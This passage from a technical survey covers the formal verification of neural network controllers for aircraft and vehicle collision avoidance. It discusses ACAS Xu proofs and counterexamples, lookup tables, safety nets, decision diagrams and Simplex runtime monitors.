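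For each cell, one program enclosed the aircraft's motion in boxes, ten for every second, so that it would not miss a collision between two readings. Another program bounded the network's outputs. Whenever there were more than five boxes, the researchers merged the closest ones to limit the number of branches. If they could not prove a cell safe, they split it into eight and tried again, at most twice.

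After about 12 days on a 24-core machine, the analysis had proved 90.3 per cent of the starting states safe. The figure was about 75 per cent for intruders approaching from the front left or front right and between 85 and 100 per cent elsewhere. The remaining starting states may be safe or unsafe, because the boxes used in the analysis include states that the aircraft cannot reach.

If real encounters were spread evenly over the starting cells, nearly one in ten would fall outside the proof, and other evidence would have to cover them.

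In 2021 Manzanas Lopez and colleagues instead analysed ten specific encounters, including a head-on approach, a tail chase and an intruder closing from the left. In each, the aircraft would collide if neither turned. They used two tools, NNV and nnenum, which represent sets of states much as zonotopes do but allow extra linear constraints on the unknowns. NNV could handle an uncertainty of 100 feet in the drone's position. When an intruder chased the drone from behind, it could do so in only one direction, because with uncertainty in both directions the sets kept splitting until the computer ran out of memory. With nnenum, the uncertainty could be 5,000 feet in one direction and 200 in the other.

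Both tools found all ten encounters safe. However, the researchers again considered only aircraft at the same altitude. They also fixed the speeds and headings exactly, so a proof for an intruder flying at 600 feet per second does not cover one flying at 601.

### Backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, aimed to cover every speed and heading for which the designers had trained the networks. They worked backwards from collisions, which let them ignore the many encounters that never come close to one.

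They also changed the system by rounding the positions, speeds and headings before they reached the network, so a computer could find the advisory for each rounded state by running the network once, without a verifier. Bak and Tran divided the possible collisions into small sets and treated each one as follows:

1. Assume that a certain advisory was in force during the last second, and compute which states one second earlier would have led to the collision.
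2. Run the network on each rounded state among them, and discard those for which it would have chosen a different advisory.
3. Repeat from the states that remain. If none do, no encounter leads to this collision. If the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range, the search has found a complete path from the start of an encounter to a collision.

Some of these paths exist only because of the rounding, so the researchers replayed each one on the original networks without rounding. If the aircraft did not collide, they rounded more finely and searched again.

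They began by rounding to 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, which gave 1,267,200 sets to check. They had hoped to prove safety, but a server with 128 virtual processors usually found a collision within a minute, and the original networks produced it too. The analysis assumed perfect sensors, a drone that responded at once, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed, all of which favoured the networks.

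| Drone's speed | Intruder's speed | What happened | Distance at the collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 ft/s | 1,113 ft/s | The network ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the slow drone did not get clear | 309 ft |
| 114 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | The network turned the drone back into the intruder's path | 254 ft |
| 964 ft/s | 1,198 ft/s | The aircraft began at different altitudes, and the network kept ordering a right turn for too long | 498 ft |
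| 111 ft/s | 390 ft/s | The network switched from weak left to strong right shortly before the collision | under 500 ft |

The drone flying at 114 feet per second would have been safe without the system. Given the starting positions and speeds, the intruder, which was approaching from behind, would have passed about 4,300 feet away if the drone had flown straight. The network output a weak right turn command more than 40 times in a row, which brought the drone back across the intruder's path.

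None of Katz and colleagues' ten properties applies at any moment of that flight, because they concern other speeds, other relative headings or other networks among the 45. Verifiers could therefore have proved all ten without revealing the collision. None of the ten required the aircraft to stay apart, and most research on these networks had focused on such properties for five years.

The collision with the slower intruder probably happened because of how the network represents the intruder's direction. It receives the direction as a number between −π and π, and both ends of that range mean "directly behind". When the intruder crossed the line behind the drone, the number jumped from one end to the other and the advisory changed sides. A local robustness proof would not have compared the inputs before and after the jump, because they are numerically far apart even though the situations are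 almost identical.

Bak and Tran also checked whether random simulation would have found the collisions. They simulated a batch of 1.5 million encounters, as many as Julian and colleagues had, and repeated this a hundred times. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 collisions on average. With a changing difference in altitude, the average was 0.07, so a tester who ran one batch had about a 93 per cent chance of seeing no collision. In 150 million runs at the same altitude, no drone flying faster than 452 feet per second collided, whereas the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second.

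None of this gives a failure rate. A drone flying at 114 feet per second may rarely meet an aircraft travelling at nearly the speed of sound. In earlier simulations, which used a statistical model of real traffic and included errors in sensing and control, the probability of a near collision was about one in 10,000 per encounter. If there were one encounter every 10,000 hours, the rate would be 10^-8 per hour, ten times the bound. But those simulations could not separate the networks' mistakes from the effects of the sensing and control errors.

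The backward method can also produce proofs. Bak and Tran restricted the drone's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and proved the rounded system safe for every intruder speed up to 1,200. The proof covered 3.7 million sets and took 32 minutes. It applies only to a drone that rounds its inputs in flight. It also checks the distance only once a second, and two aircraft meeting head-on at 1,200 feet per second each could pass through the 500-foot zone between checks. Bak and Tran say known techniques could extend the analysis to every moment.

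### Proving a rule and checking the network against it

A forward analysis stops at a fixed time. Twenty seconds may be enough for an encounter between aircraft, but one car may follow another for hours. VerSAILLE, the method Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer present in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), avoids the time limit by dealing with the vehicle and the network separately.

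One approach starts from a control rule that specifies which commands are acceptable in each state. A specialist proves the rule safe using a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of the argument. The proof relies on an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start, rules out a collision, and remains true after every period in which the controller obeys the rule. By induction, the invariant holds for as long as the controller obeys the rule.

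For the vehicle approaching a wall, the invariant is d ≥ 0 and the rule is 0 ≤ v ≤ d. A vehicle d metres from the wall that moves at d metres per second or less cannot pass the wall within a second, so d ≥ 0 still holds when the network issues its next command. Writing g(d) for the network's output, the verifier then has to prove that

if d ≥ 0, then 0 ≤ g(d) ≤ d.

The network in the example commands d/2, which satisfies the condition at every distance. This proves the network safe for all time, whereas interval arithmetic failed after two seconds. Like the properties of Katz and colleagues, the condition concerns a single output, but it guarantees safety because it comes from a proof about how the vehicle moves.

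Realistic rules are harder to check. A car's stopping distance grows with the square of its speed, so the limits on acceptable commands are curved, and standard verifiers handle only straight limits. Teuber and colleagues wrote software that approximates the curves with straight lines, passes the result to the verifier nnenum, and checks any apparent counterexample against the exact curves. Checking a network that controls a car following another took between 47 and 300 seconds.

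They also used a rule from an earlier formal analysis of ACAS X to analyse networks that issue vertical advisories to aircraft, such as "do not climb". Each network handles one previous advisory and has six hidden layers of 45 neurons. The analysis covered only intruders in level flight and left out "clear of conflict" advisories. They proved two of the eight networks safe, in about 20 minutes each. The other six were unsafe, and each had between 5,259 and 49,428 separate regions of failure. In one case, the network issues a descend advisory to an aircraft previously advised to climb, and a near collision follows six seconds later.

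The two safe networks do not make the system safe, because another network takes over whenever the advisory changes. A partial search with climbing and descending intruders also found failures in both networks.

These networks, with 270 neurons each, were the largest the researchers had verified. Earlier proofs that held for all time had reached about 30 neurons in similar settings. The researchers say the main obstacle to further case studies is a shortage of networks that are safe for all time. They had trained a network to steer an airship in gusty wind. It performed very well on average, but the analysis showed that unlikely gusts could make it fail in large parts of its input space.

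### Allowing for small errors

These proofs treat every number as exact, and a rule that is safe on that assumption may fail under the slightest error. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, give the example of a robot that can only move towards a wall. When it reaches the wall, its speed must be zero, and any error that makes the speed positive causes a crash. Repeated small errors can use up any margin gained by stopping earlier, so the robot needs to be able to reverse.

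The researchers describe this as a game in which an opponent may alter each sensor reading and each command by up to a fixed amount. A rule is robust if the controller always has an acceptable command that remains safe whatever the opponent does, and the verifier must prove that the network always chooses such a command. Suppose the vehicle in the earlier example can reverse and its speed may be wrong by up to δ. The condition becomes

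if d ≥ 0 and |ε| ≤ δ, then d − (g(d) + ε) ≥ 0.

The network that commands d/2 now fails, because any positive error at the wall carries the vehicle through it. A network that commands d/2 − δ would pass.

The error allowance can cover imprecise sensors and brakes as well as the rounding errors that have invalidated other proofs. The final step is to choose a number format for each calculation that keeps the total rounding error within δ, so the guarantee also covers the program that runs on the hardware.

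Allowing for errors increased the proof time for a 256-neuron car-following network from two minutes to nine. The researchers first had to change the rule, which had relied on the brakes delivering exactly their maximum force. They also proved that the two safe vertical-advisory networks were robust to small errors, which took 19 and 27 minutes.

### Barrier certificates and controllers trained by reward

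Both of these methods need a rule that somebody has already proved safe. A *barrier certificate* is a function V that takes the place of the invariant, and a computer can search for one. If f(x, u) is the state that follows x under the command u, and g is the network, then V must satisfy three conditions:

- V(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state x;
- V(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x;
- if V(x) ≤ 0, then V(f(x, g(x))) ≤ 0.

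V starts at or below zero and can never rise above it, so the vehicle never enters an unsafe state. In the wall example, V(d) = −d works. For more complicated vehicles, researchers often train a second neural network to serve as V, and a verifier checks the conditions on the two networks together.

This approach suits reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns from rewards by trial and error and nobody specifies the right command for each state. Mandal, Amir and colleagues, in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024), used it for a spacecraft docking with another. The state has four dimensions, two for position and two for velocity. The spacecraft must obey a speed limit that tightens as it approaches, and it must eventually arrive. To guarantee arrival, the researchers required V to fall by at least a fixed amount at every step outside the docking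 region:

V(x) − V(f(x, g(x))) ≥ ε.

V cannot fall for ever because it has a lower limit, so the spacecraft must reach the docking region. The researchers trained the controller and V together. Whenever the verifier found a violation, they added it to the training data and retrained, until the verifier found no more.

Mandal and colleagues had to simplify the problem to get a proof. They cut the controller's two hidden layers from 256 neurons each to 20, and in training they started the vehicle 5 metres from its target instead of 150. They also changed the rewards after using the verifier to find that the original network sometimes steered away from the target for many steps before turning round.

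In a separate proof, they divided the positions and velocities into 71 regions and showed that, from any point in these regions, the spacecraft comes closer or slows down within 12 steps. This guarantees that it will eventually start to approach, but not that it will arrive. Reachability analysis failed on the same problem because the computed sets allowed paths that circled forever or left the region under study. Dividing the space more finely did not remove these paths.

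### What the proofs assume

All these proofs concern a mathematical model of the vehicle and its surroundings. In the ACAS Xu studies, the drone turns at the full rate immediately, whereas a real aircraft must first bank. *ACAS Xu Benchmarks* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) provides simulation code for both this simple model and one with the dynamics of an F-16, so researchers can test how much the difference matters.

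The models also restrict how other vehicles move. The intruder flies straight in all three ACAS Xu studies. Some restriction is unavoidable, because a faster aircraft trying to hit the drone can defeat the system. In the car-following example, the car ahead keeps a constant speed, so the proof does not cover hard braking, which is one of the main dangers for a driver following another car.

If the proof is correct, a catastrophe of the kind it covers can happen only after an assumption has failed. So

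rate of catastrophe = rate at which the assumptions fail × probability of catastrophe when they do.

The proof supplies neither number on the right. Suppose a drone meets an intruder on a collision course once in 10,000 hours, and one such intruder in ten turns or changes speed. Encounters outside the proof then occur at a rate of 10^-5 per hour, so the network can fail in at most one in 10,000 of them if it is to meet the bound of 10^-9 per hour. By the rule of three, supporting that figure would take 30,000 simulated encounters with manoeuvring intruders and no collisions. Without a proof, it would take 300,000 collision-free encounters of all kinds. A proof that covers nine encounters in ten therefore reduces the testing only tenfold, and the simulated intruders must still manoeuvre as real ones do.

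Limits on sensor error raise a similar problem. Suppose the proof allows for errors of up to six standard deviations and the errors follow a normal distribution. About one reading in 500 million will then exceed the limit. At one reading a second, that happens about once in 140,000 hours. That rate is about 7,000 times the bound, although a single bad reading will often do no harm. Raising the limit to 7.3 standard deviations would lower the calculated rate to about 10^-9 per hour. But engineers could not confirm from data that the errors follow a normal distribution so far from the average, for the same reason that they cannot test a network to 10^-9.

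Even so, the assumptions are easier to study than the network. Engineers can measure sensor errors and record how other aircraft manoeuvre without knowing the network's weights. Unlike a failure-free record, those measurements remain valid after engineers retrain the network. They would have to repeat the proof, but that usually takes minutes or hours for networks of the sizes verified so far.

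## Lookup tables as reference, fallback and replacement

A proof needs a specification, and ACAS Xu has a nearly complete one. EUROCAE, the European standards body for aviation electronics, issued the system's standard, ED-275, in December 2020. Lookup tables define the system's decisions, and they suit certification because they have a finite number of entries and each entry always gives the same advisory. Engineers can compare a copy with the original entry by entry, and once the system rounds every state to the table's grid, that comparison covers every input. They can use the tables to evaluate a network, to override it where it errs, or to replace it.

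### Checking networks against the tables

Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 public ACAS Xu networks, one for each previous advisory, with the standard's tables. The networks agreed with the tables 92 to 99 per cent of the time when the correct advisory was "clear of conflict", but only 57 to 70 per cent of the time when it was a turn.

An average over all states would hide this gap. When the intruder is more than 10,000 feet away, about 95 per cent of the tables' advisories are "clear of conflict", so a network that never ordered a turn would still score about 95 per cent there. Within 5,000 feet, the share drops to 15 per cent. The costs behind the advisories also jump from 0 to 15,000 at short range, and small networks reproduce such jumps poorly.

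The result for turns probably makes networks in general look worse than they are, because the public networks seem to have been trained on a different table. Bak and Tran describe these networks as a compression of an early prototype. The networks use nine values for the time to loss of vertical separation, while the 2020 tables have ten. The early table that Julian and colleagues compressed had about a quarter as many states as the 2020 tables, and their network matched it in 90 to 94 per cent of the states where the table's advisory was a turn.

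*Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, by Irfan, Julian and colleagues, reports a similarly good result for 50 networks trained and tested on one prototype table for small drones. The networks chose the table's advisory in 94.4 per cent of its 121 million states, although that figure includes the easy "clear of conflict" states.

Boniol and colleagues also do not say which table entries they used. Each of their five networks handles only aircraft at the same altitude. If they compared these networks with entries for every value of the time to loss of vertical separation, some of the disagreement came from running the wrong network.

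Their comparison still matters for verification research. Most proofs and counterexamples about ACAS Xu concern the public networks, and engineers cannot assume those results hold for a system built on the 2020 tables.

### A network with a safety net

A network that sometimes departs from the table may be acceptable if its developers know exactly where it does so, because they can then store the table's answers for those states in a *safety net*. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes how this works in flight. A conventional program first checks whether the current state is in the safety net. If it is, the program issues the stored advisory. Otherwise, it runs the network.

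The first safety net for ACAS Xu dates from 2021. Its designers built it in four steps:

1. Divide the space of inputs into boxes whose corners are neighbouring grid points.
2. For each box, list the advisories that the table gives at the corners.
3. Try to prove that the network gives only those advisories anywhere in the box.
4. If the proof fails, add the box to the safety net.

They considered only aircraft at the same altitude and fixed the drone's speed at 438 feet per second and the intruder's at 414, which they regarded as the worst case most of the time. This left 304,000 boxes. DeepPoly, a fast approximate verifier, checked all of them in about 15 minutes. Exact solvers, including Reluplex, then took 48 to 63 hours on the boxes DeepPoly had not settled, which were mainly where the system orders turns.

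If the speeds may vary, each of the two speeds adds 11 intervals, and the number of boxes rises to

304,000 × 11 × 11 = 36.8 million.

(The designers wrote this total as 36,784 × 10^6 with a decimal comma, which is easy to misread as 36.8 billion.) At the same rate, the exact solvers would take 8 to 10 months. Covering all ten values of the time to loss of vertical separation would take seven to nine years, but the boxes are independent, so a hundred such computers could finish in about a month. Boxes with two more dimensions may be harder to check, but verifiers have become much faster since 2021.

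The safety net needs little memory if the network is good. Each box takes 24 bytes to store its upper and lower limits in three dimensions. For the public networks, the failed boxes took up 974 kilobytes, or about 40,600 boxes, which is 13 per cent of the total. The designers also trained new networks of the same shape on the standard's tables, and these needed only 4.1 kilobytes, or about 170 boxes. Since the shape was the same, the training must explain the difference, which supports the suspicion that the public networks learned from another table.

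The designers trained the new networks on every table entry and tested them on the same entries. Such a test would normally overstate a network's performance, but here the entries are the whole specification, so the aim is to memorise them.

If the same share of boxes failed when the speeds varied, the safety net would take about 0.8 megabytes for the new networks and 196 megabytes for the public ones. Boniol and colleagues cite a later figure of about 65 megabytes, from Clavière's doctoral thesis, for the networks and safety net together with one of the table's variables fixed. The new networks' 4.1 kilobytes may therefore reflect an unusually easy case.

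If the table gives strong left at one corner of a box and strong right at another, the proofs also allow the network to output either one anywhere inside the box, and even to alternate between them as the aircraft move. In about 87 per cent of the boxes, all corners have the same advisory and the network must match it. The remaining boxes lie on the boundaries between advisories, where changing direction at the wrong moment can be dangerous. In one of the collisions that Bak and Tran found, the network switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before impact.

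A safety net can also store single points instead of boxes. In *Towards Certifiable AI in Aviation*, Christensen, Zaeske and colleagues (2024) describe such a design from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), a *sparse table* that contains only the points where the networks are known to fail. They propose a general data format for these tables and ways to organise them so that a computer can find an entry quickly in flight. They developed the method for openCAS, an open-source version of ACAS X, the family of systems that includes ACAS Xu. Their software also maps the networks' decisions as any two inputs vary, so engineers can look for irregularities by eye.

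A computer can find the faulty grid points by running the network at each one, without any proof, but the network may still err between the points unless the system first rounds each state to the grid. Jia and Rinard (2021) proposed this rounding step in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*. Rounding has the same effect as looking up the nearest entry in a table, a method that had given acceptable accuracy in ACAS simulations.

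Rounding also makes it easier to prove whole encounters safe. Bak and Tran fixed the drone's speed at 200 feet per second and the intruder's at 185, and proved the rounded system safe in 61 seconds. An earlier method, which had to compute limits on the networks' outputs over 74 million regions, took 227 processor hours for a simpler system with smaller networks.

### Replacing the network with an exact diagram

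A network that receives only rounded inputs is a compressed copy of a table. A table can also be compressed without introducing errors, for example as a *binary decision diagram*, a graph of yes-or-no tests.

Suppose a drone should turn if the intruder is close and is also either ahead or fast. A complete tree that asks "ahead?", then "fast?", then "close?" contains seven tests: one at the top, two in the middle and four at the bottom. Two rules make it smaller:

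- If two parts of the tree are identical, keep one and lead both paths to it.
- If both answers to a test lead to the same place, remove the test.

For three of the four "close?" tests, the drone should turn if the answer is yes and fly on if it is no, so these tests can be merged into one. The fourth applies when the intruder is neither ahead nor fast. The drone then flies on whether or not the intruder is close, so this test can be removed. When the intruder is ahead, both answers to "fast?" now lead to the same "close?" test, so that "fast?" test can be removed too. The three remaining tests give the correct answer in all eight cases.

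The order of the questions affects the diagram's size. Asking "ahead?", "close?" and then "fast?" leaves four tests instead of three. For any given order, each table has only one fully reduced diagram, so a computer can check whether two tables are equivalent by comparing their diagrams in the same order.

Boniol and colleagues converted the five ACAS Xu tables into such diagrams. They numbered the grid values of each variable and wrote the numbers in binary, which gave 30 yes-or-no inputs. They used a *Gray code*, in which consecutive numbers differ in only one digit. Neighbouring states usually have the same advisory, so this numbering lets them share more of the diagram.

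For the table that applies after a strong right turn, their initial order gave a diagram with 902,180 tests. An automatic search for a better order cut this by 46 per cent, to 483,638. The new order begins with the leading digits of the distance, angles and speeds, and puts the time to loss of vertical separation last. That time therefore seems to influence the advisory less than the other variables, and the researchers question whether it was a good basis for dividing the public networks.

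They turned the diagrams into about 1.5 million lines of C code and checked the code against every entry in the tables. Each compiled diagram takes 1.8 to 2.8 megabytes, compared with 944 megabytes for each original table, and the diagrams take 11.9 megabytes in total. Much of the saving comes from leaving out the costs. A table that stored only the winning advisory, in three bits per state, would take 34 megabytes, which is still 12 to 19 times the size of a compiled diagram.

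The 45 networks need only 2.4 megabytes, but they are not exact. A simple list of corrections at grid points would need about 4.5 bytes for each wrong state: 30 bits to identify the state, three for the previous advisory and three for the correct one. The networks and the list together would take less memory than the diagrams only if the networks were wrong in fewer than about 0.5 per cent of states. Irfan and colleagues' networks were wrong in 5.6 per cent of the states in their own table. Saving memory is therefore no longer a strong reason to use a network for ACAS Xu's horizontal advisories.

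The diagrams also run quickly on small computers. Boniol and colleagues timed them on several machines, with ten million random states on each, using the table for a previous strong right turn.

| Computer | Network, average (longest), microseconds | Diagram, average (longest), microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop | 1.6 (3,010) | 0.5 (2,640) |
| BeagleBone Green | 514 (16,358) | 7.4 (5,786) |
| BeagleBone X15 | 72 (5,267) | 2.9 (1,064) |
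| RISC-V board | 279 (4,574) | 5.4 (404) |
| Kria KR260 | 199 (1,400) | 3.1 (188) |

All these times are far below the one second available for each decision. The network times may be unreliable, because the shortest on the desktop was 9 nanoseconds, too short for about 13,000 multiplications. The original table averaged 123 microseconds on the desktop and did not fit on the small boards.

A safety assessor cares most about the longest possible running time, which a diagram's structure limits. No path contains more than 32 tests, including two that select an advisory, and the program needs to follow at most four paths. The much longer times in the table probably come from the rest of the computer, such as interruptions by the operating system. When the researchers put the diagram on a programmable chip with no operating system, the longest run took 2.2 microseconds, but that one diagram filled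 more than 70 per cent of the chip's memory, so the chip could not hold all five.

### Checking properties on the diagrams

An exact diagram also makes it easy to check a property for every table entry. Engineers build another diagram for the property's conditions and combine the two to find states where the conditions hold but the advisory is wrong. If the combined diagram is empty, the property holds. Otherwise, it contains all the counterexamples.

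Boniol and colleagues applied this method to the ten properties that Katz and colleagues had written for the networks. Nine of the properties apply to all five tables and one applies to a single table, which makes 46 cases. The property held in 36 cases and failed in 10. The properties that forbid "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead held in all five tables. Boniol and colleagues concluded that some properties Katz and colleagues had proved for networks are false for the tables.

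Their evidence for this is weaker than it first appears, because none of the ten failures clearly contradicts an earlier proof. Six concern properties 1 and 2, which are about the scores of the advisories. The diagrams contain no scores, so the researchers must have checked some other version of these properties. The other four concern properties 5 and 7. Katz and colleagues had reached no answer on property 7 and had proved property 5 only for a network whose previous advisory was "clear of conflict". The table for that advisory also satisfies property 5.

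The method can also handle conditions that compare two inputs, whereas network verifiers usually work with a separate range for each input. Boniol and colleagues proved that all five tables give "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly behind the drone, at least 8,500 feet away, on nearly the same heading and no faster than the drone.

The diagrams store only the winning advisories and omit the costs, which limits what they can replace. When there are several intruders, ACAS Xu needs the costs for each one because it combines them before choosing an advisory. Adding the costs would require about 15 more bits and make the diagrams much larger.

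Scores can matter with one intruder too. The system that Julian and colleagues describe allows for imperfect sensors by considering several possible states. It weights each state by its probability and picks the advisory with the best average score. Suppose lower scores are better and two states are equally likely. In one, strong left scores 0 and strong right scores 10, and in the other these scores are reversed. "Clear of conflict" scores 4 in both. Each strong turn averages 5, so the system should choose "clear of conflict", although it is the best choice in neither state. The diagrams would give only strong left for one state and strong right for the other, so the system could not find this compromise.

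### Converting a network into a decision tree

Engineers can also convert an existing network into an equivalent set of explicit tests. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, do this for ReLU networks that choose from a fixed list of actions. Their method produces a decision tree in which each test compares a weighted sum of the inputs with a limit.

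In one of their examples, a network has a single hidden neuron, z = max(0, x), and chooses the highest-scoring of three actions, whose scores are 0.001, 0 and z. The decision tree first tests whether x is positive. If it isn't, z is 0 and the tree chooses action 1. If it is, z equals x, and the tree tests whether x exceeds 0.001. It chooses action 3 if so and action 1 otherwise. These two tests replace the network for every possible value of x, without rounding x to a grid.

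For a larger network, the algorithm continues splitting on the signs of neurons and then on which output is highest. Before each split, it checks that both answers are possible, which avoids creating useless branches. If a network has n inputs and h hidden layers of w neurons each, and chooses among m actions, the number of tests grows at most in proportion to

(w^n / n!)^h × 2^m.

This formula gives a manageable tree size for narrow networks with few inputs. For an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons, it gives about 10^40. The real tree could be far smaller, but the formula doesn't guarantee that anyone could build it.

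The researchers tested the method on two standard control problems. In one, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and its controller has two inputs. In the other, a cart balances a pole, and its controller has four inputs. Each conversion took less than a minute. For the car, verifying the trees was up to 21 times faster than verifying the networks, but for the cart it was only up to twice as fast.

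The tree reproduces the network's mistakes as well as its correct decisions, so engineers still have to compare it with a specification. It also matches the network only in exact arithmetic.

A decision tree with simple tests, such as "is the distance less than 5,000 feet?", is easier for a reviewer to read than a binary diagram, which tests individual digits of a coded number. Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams*, combine readable tests with the merging of identical parts. On standard control problems, their diagrams closed 88 per cent of the average gap in size between binary diagrams and the smaller decision trees. In half the cases they were no larger than the trees. Such diagrams could help engineers trace a decision back to a requirement, but one with hundreds of thousands of tests would be too large to review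 by hand.

### How tables grow with the number of inputs

A table with k values for each of n inputs has k^n entries, so every added input multiplies its size by k. ACAS Xu's tables remain manageable because a few numbers describe an encounter with one intruder. Including a second intruder in the same table would add another distance, two angles, a speed and a time to loss of vertical separation. On the existing grid, this would multiply the 89.8 million states in each table by 7.5 million. Even at three bits per state, one table would take about 250 terabytes. The system avoids this growth by looking up each intruder separately and combining the costs, but no single table entry then describes how it handles both intruders.

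Lookup tables are infeasible for camera input. A table of every possible black-and-white picture of only 8 by 8 pixels would take about 7 million terabytes. A binary decision diagram might compress the table if large groups of pictures had the same answer, but nobody has a specification from which to fill in the answers.

### Between the grid points

Aircraft are almost never at a grid point. ACAS Xu uses the nearest one, which gives a definite advisory for every state but means that a tiny movement across a midpoint can change the advisory. An exact copy of the table preserves this behaviour but does not show that the grid is fine enough for the nearest point's advisory to be safe.

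The version of ACAS X for airliners, which gives vertical advisories such as "do not climb", instead interpolates between the scores at surrounding points. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) shows that an advisory can then score best in the middle of a cell even if it scores best at none of the corners. This happens in the earlier example if the two equally likely states are neighbouring grid points, with "clear of conflict" scoring best halfway between them.

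Checking the advisory at every grid point is therefore not enough to show that an interpolated table is safe. If all the corners of a cell have the same advisory, that advisory also wins everywhere inside, but being safe at the corners does not guarantee that it is safe throughout the cell for every possible rule. If the corners have different advisories, engineers must also find out which ones can win inside. Jeannin and colleagues proposed proving that no unsafe advisory can win anywhere in a cell, and dividing the cell into smaller ones if the proof fails.

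### Errors in the table itself

A neural network that perfectly copies a lookup table is only as safe as the table. Jeannin and colleagues examined the airliner tables with the team developing them. For each advisory, they worked out a *safe region*, a set of positions and speeds from which following the advisory avoids a collision. They used a proof assistant to show that these regions are correct for their model of the two aircraft. A computer could then use simple arithmetic to check whether the table's advisory was safe at each grid point.

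They checked 648,591,384,375 grid points. Assuming a three-second pilot response, they found 15.2 billion counterexamples (2.3 per cent of the points), where the advisory might lead to a collision and a different one would have been safer. With an immediate response, the figure was 2.4 per cent. The other points were either safe or had no better advisory available.

In one counterexample, the aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute towards an intruder that is 1,200 feet higher and descending at the same rate. They are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 180 feet per second. If neither changes course, they pass through the same altitude after 12 seconds, still more than 1,800 feet apart. The table's advisory is "do not climb". The aircraft levels off, the intruder descends to its altitude, and they collide about 20 seconds after the advisory. The main cause was an inaccurate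 estimate of when the two aircraft would meet horizontally, and the developers began improving that part of the system.

In another counterexample, the table gives no warning although an intruder is 150 feet away horizontally, 1,000 feet higher and descending at 3,000 feet per minute. An immediate order to descend would avoid the collision. If the system waits one second and the pilot starts climbing during that second, even the strongest descent order comes too late.

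The 2.3 per cent is not a failure rate, because aircraft encounter some grid points far more often than others and the analysis assumed that the pilot would follow the same advisory indefinitely. In many of the counterexamples, ACAS X would have corrected the advisory later. The model also left out adjustments the system makes in flight, for example near the ground. But it assumed perfect sensors and aircraft that do not turn, so it could have missed other dangerous situations.

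The designers had optimised the table to make collisions unlikely and avoid unnecessary advisories, but had not required every entry to be safe. Jeannin and colleagues discussed several ways to add that requirement. The designers could assign unsafe advisories a prohibitive penalty when computing the table, or penalise them through the adjustments made in flight. A separate component could also check the final advisory against the safe regions and replace it if necessary.

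## Runtime monitors and backup controllers

A component that checks each advisory and replaces the unsafe ones could protect against mistakes by either a neural network or a lookup table. In the *Simplex* arrangement, a network controls the vehicle only while a simpler, trusted controller could still take over in time to keep it safe. The safety case then depends mostly on the trusted controller and the logic that switches to it, so engineers have to show much less about the network.

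The idea dates from 1994, when engineers wanted a safe way to try out new controllers on critical systems. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, describe its three parts:

- the main controller, here the network, which performs well but comes with no guarantee of safety;
- the backup controller, which uses established methods and may do no more than bring the vehicle to a halt;
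- the runtime monitor, which decides at every step whose commands reach the vehicle.

### When the monitor has to switch

A state is *recoverable* if the backup controller could take over from it and keep the vehicle safe. The monitor has to switch to the backup while the vehicle is still in a recoverable state. Because the monitor checks only at intervals, it can leave the network in control only if the vehicle will still be in a recoverable state at the next check, whatever the network commands until then.

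Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, and the backup can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Braking from speed v at a rate a takes a distance of v²/(2a), which is 40 metres. A monitor that waited until the obstacle was 40 metres away would switch too late. If it checks every 0.1 seconds and the brakes take another 0.4 seconds to respond, the vehicle may spend t = 0.5 seconds under the network's last commands. In the worst case, the network accelerates at A = 2 metres per second squared throughout that time. The monitor may therefore leave the network in control only if the distance d to the obstacle satisfies

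d > vt + At²/2 + (v + At)²/(2a).

At 20 metres per second, the right-hand side is 10 + 0.25 + 44.1, or about 54.4 metres. With a threshold of 40 metres, the vehicle could still be travelling at 12 metres per second when it hit the obstacle.

| Speed | Switching distance on a dry road (braking at 5 m/s²) | Switching distance on a wet road (braking at 2.5 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 18 m | 30 m |
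| 20 m/s | 55 m | 99 m |
| 30 m/s | 112 m | 208 m |

A monitor that cannot measure road grip has to apply wet-road limits, so on dry days it will often take control from a network that was driving safely.

The rule is easy to prove safe. If the inequality holds at one check, the backup can still stop the vehicle at the next, whatever the network commands in between. The proof does not use the network's weights, so it is no harder for a network with 138 million parameters than for one with 13,000, even if the network takes camera images as input. The proof assumes that the obstacle stays still, the distance reading is accurate and the brakes work as specified.

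The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the network. If it used the same threshold in both directions, control might switch rapidly between the network and the backup, which can make the system unstable even if each controller is stable on its own. Designers therefore usually make the condition for returning to the network stricter than the condition for leaving it.

### A pendulum and a rover

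Nesti and colleagues built two such systems. In the first, a motor turns a horizontal arm to balance a pole at its end. The main controller was a network with 769 weights and constants, and the backup was a standard linear controller. Two angles and their rates of change make up the state x. The researchers calculated a matrix P such that the backup should be able to recover from any state in which

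xᵀPx < 1.

This quantity is zero when the pole is perfectly balanced. The backup took over when the quantity reached 1 and handed back control once it fell below 0.1. When someone pushed the pole, the network moved it closer to falling, and the backup brought it back toward balance.

Strictly, the monitor should test the state it predicts for the next step, because one bad command might move the pole from inside the region to a state from which it cannot recover. Nesti and colleagues left out the prediction because computing time was limited and their estimate of the region was cautious. In the slowest of 10,000 cycles, sending the state to the network and getting a command back took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available. They checked the edge of the region by simulation, varying the model's parameters by 5 per cent, and found no state from which the backup failed. They acknowledge that such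 sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee.

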